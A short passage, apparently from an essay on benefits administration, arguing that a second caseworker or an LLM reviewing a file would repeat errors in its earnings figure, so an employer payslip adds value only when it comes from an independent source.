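For a different kind of check, the benefits agency might obtain a payslip from the employer. A second caseworker or LLM would start from the earnings figure in the file, as Michigan's staff did with averaged wages, and would repeat any mistake in it. The payslip would help only if the figure in the file came from another source, because an employer that had supplied a wrong figure might confirm it when asked again.
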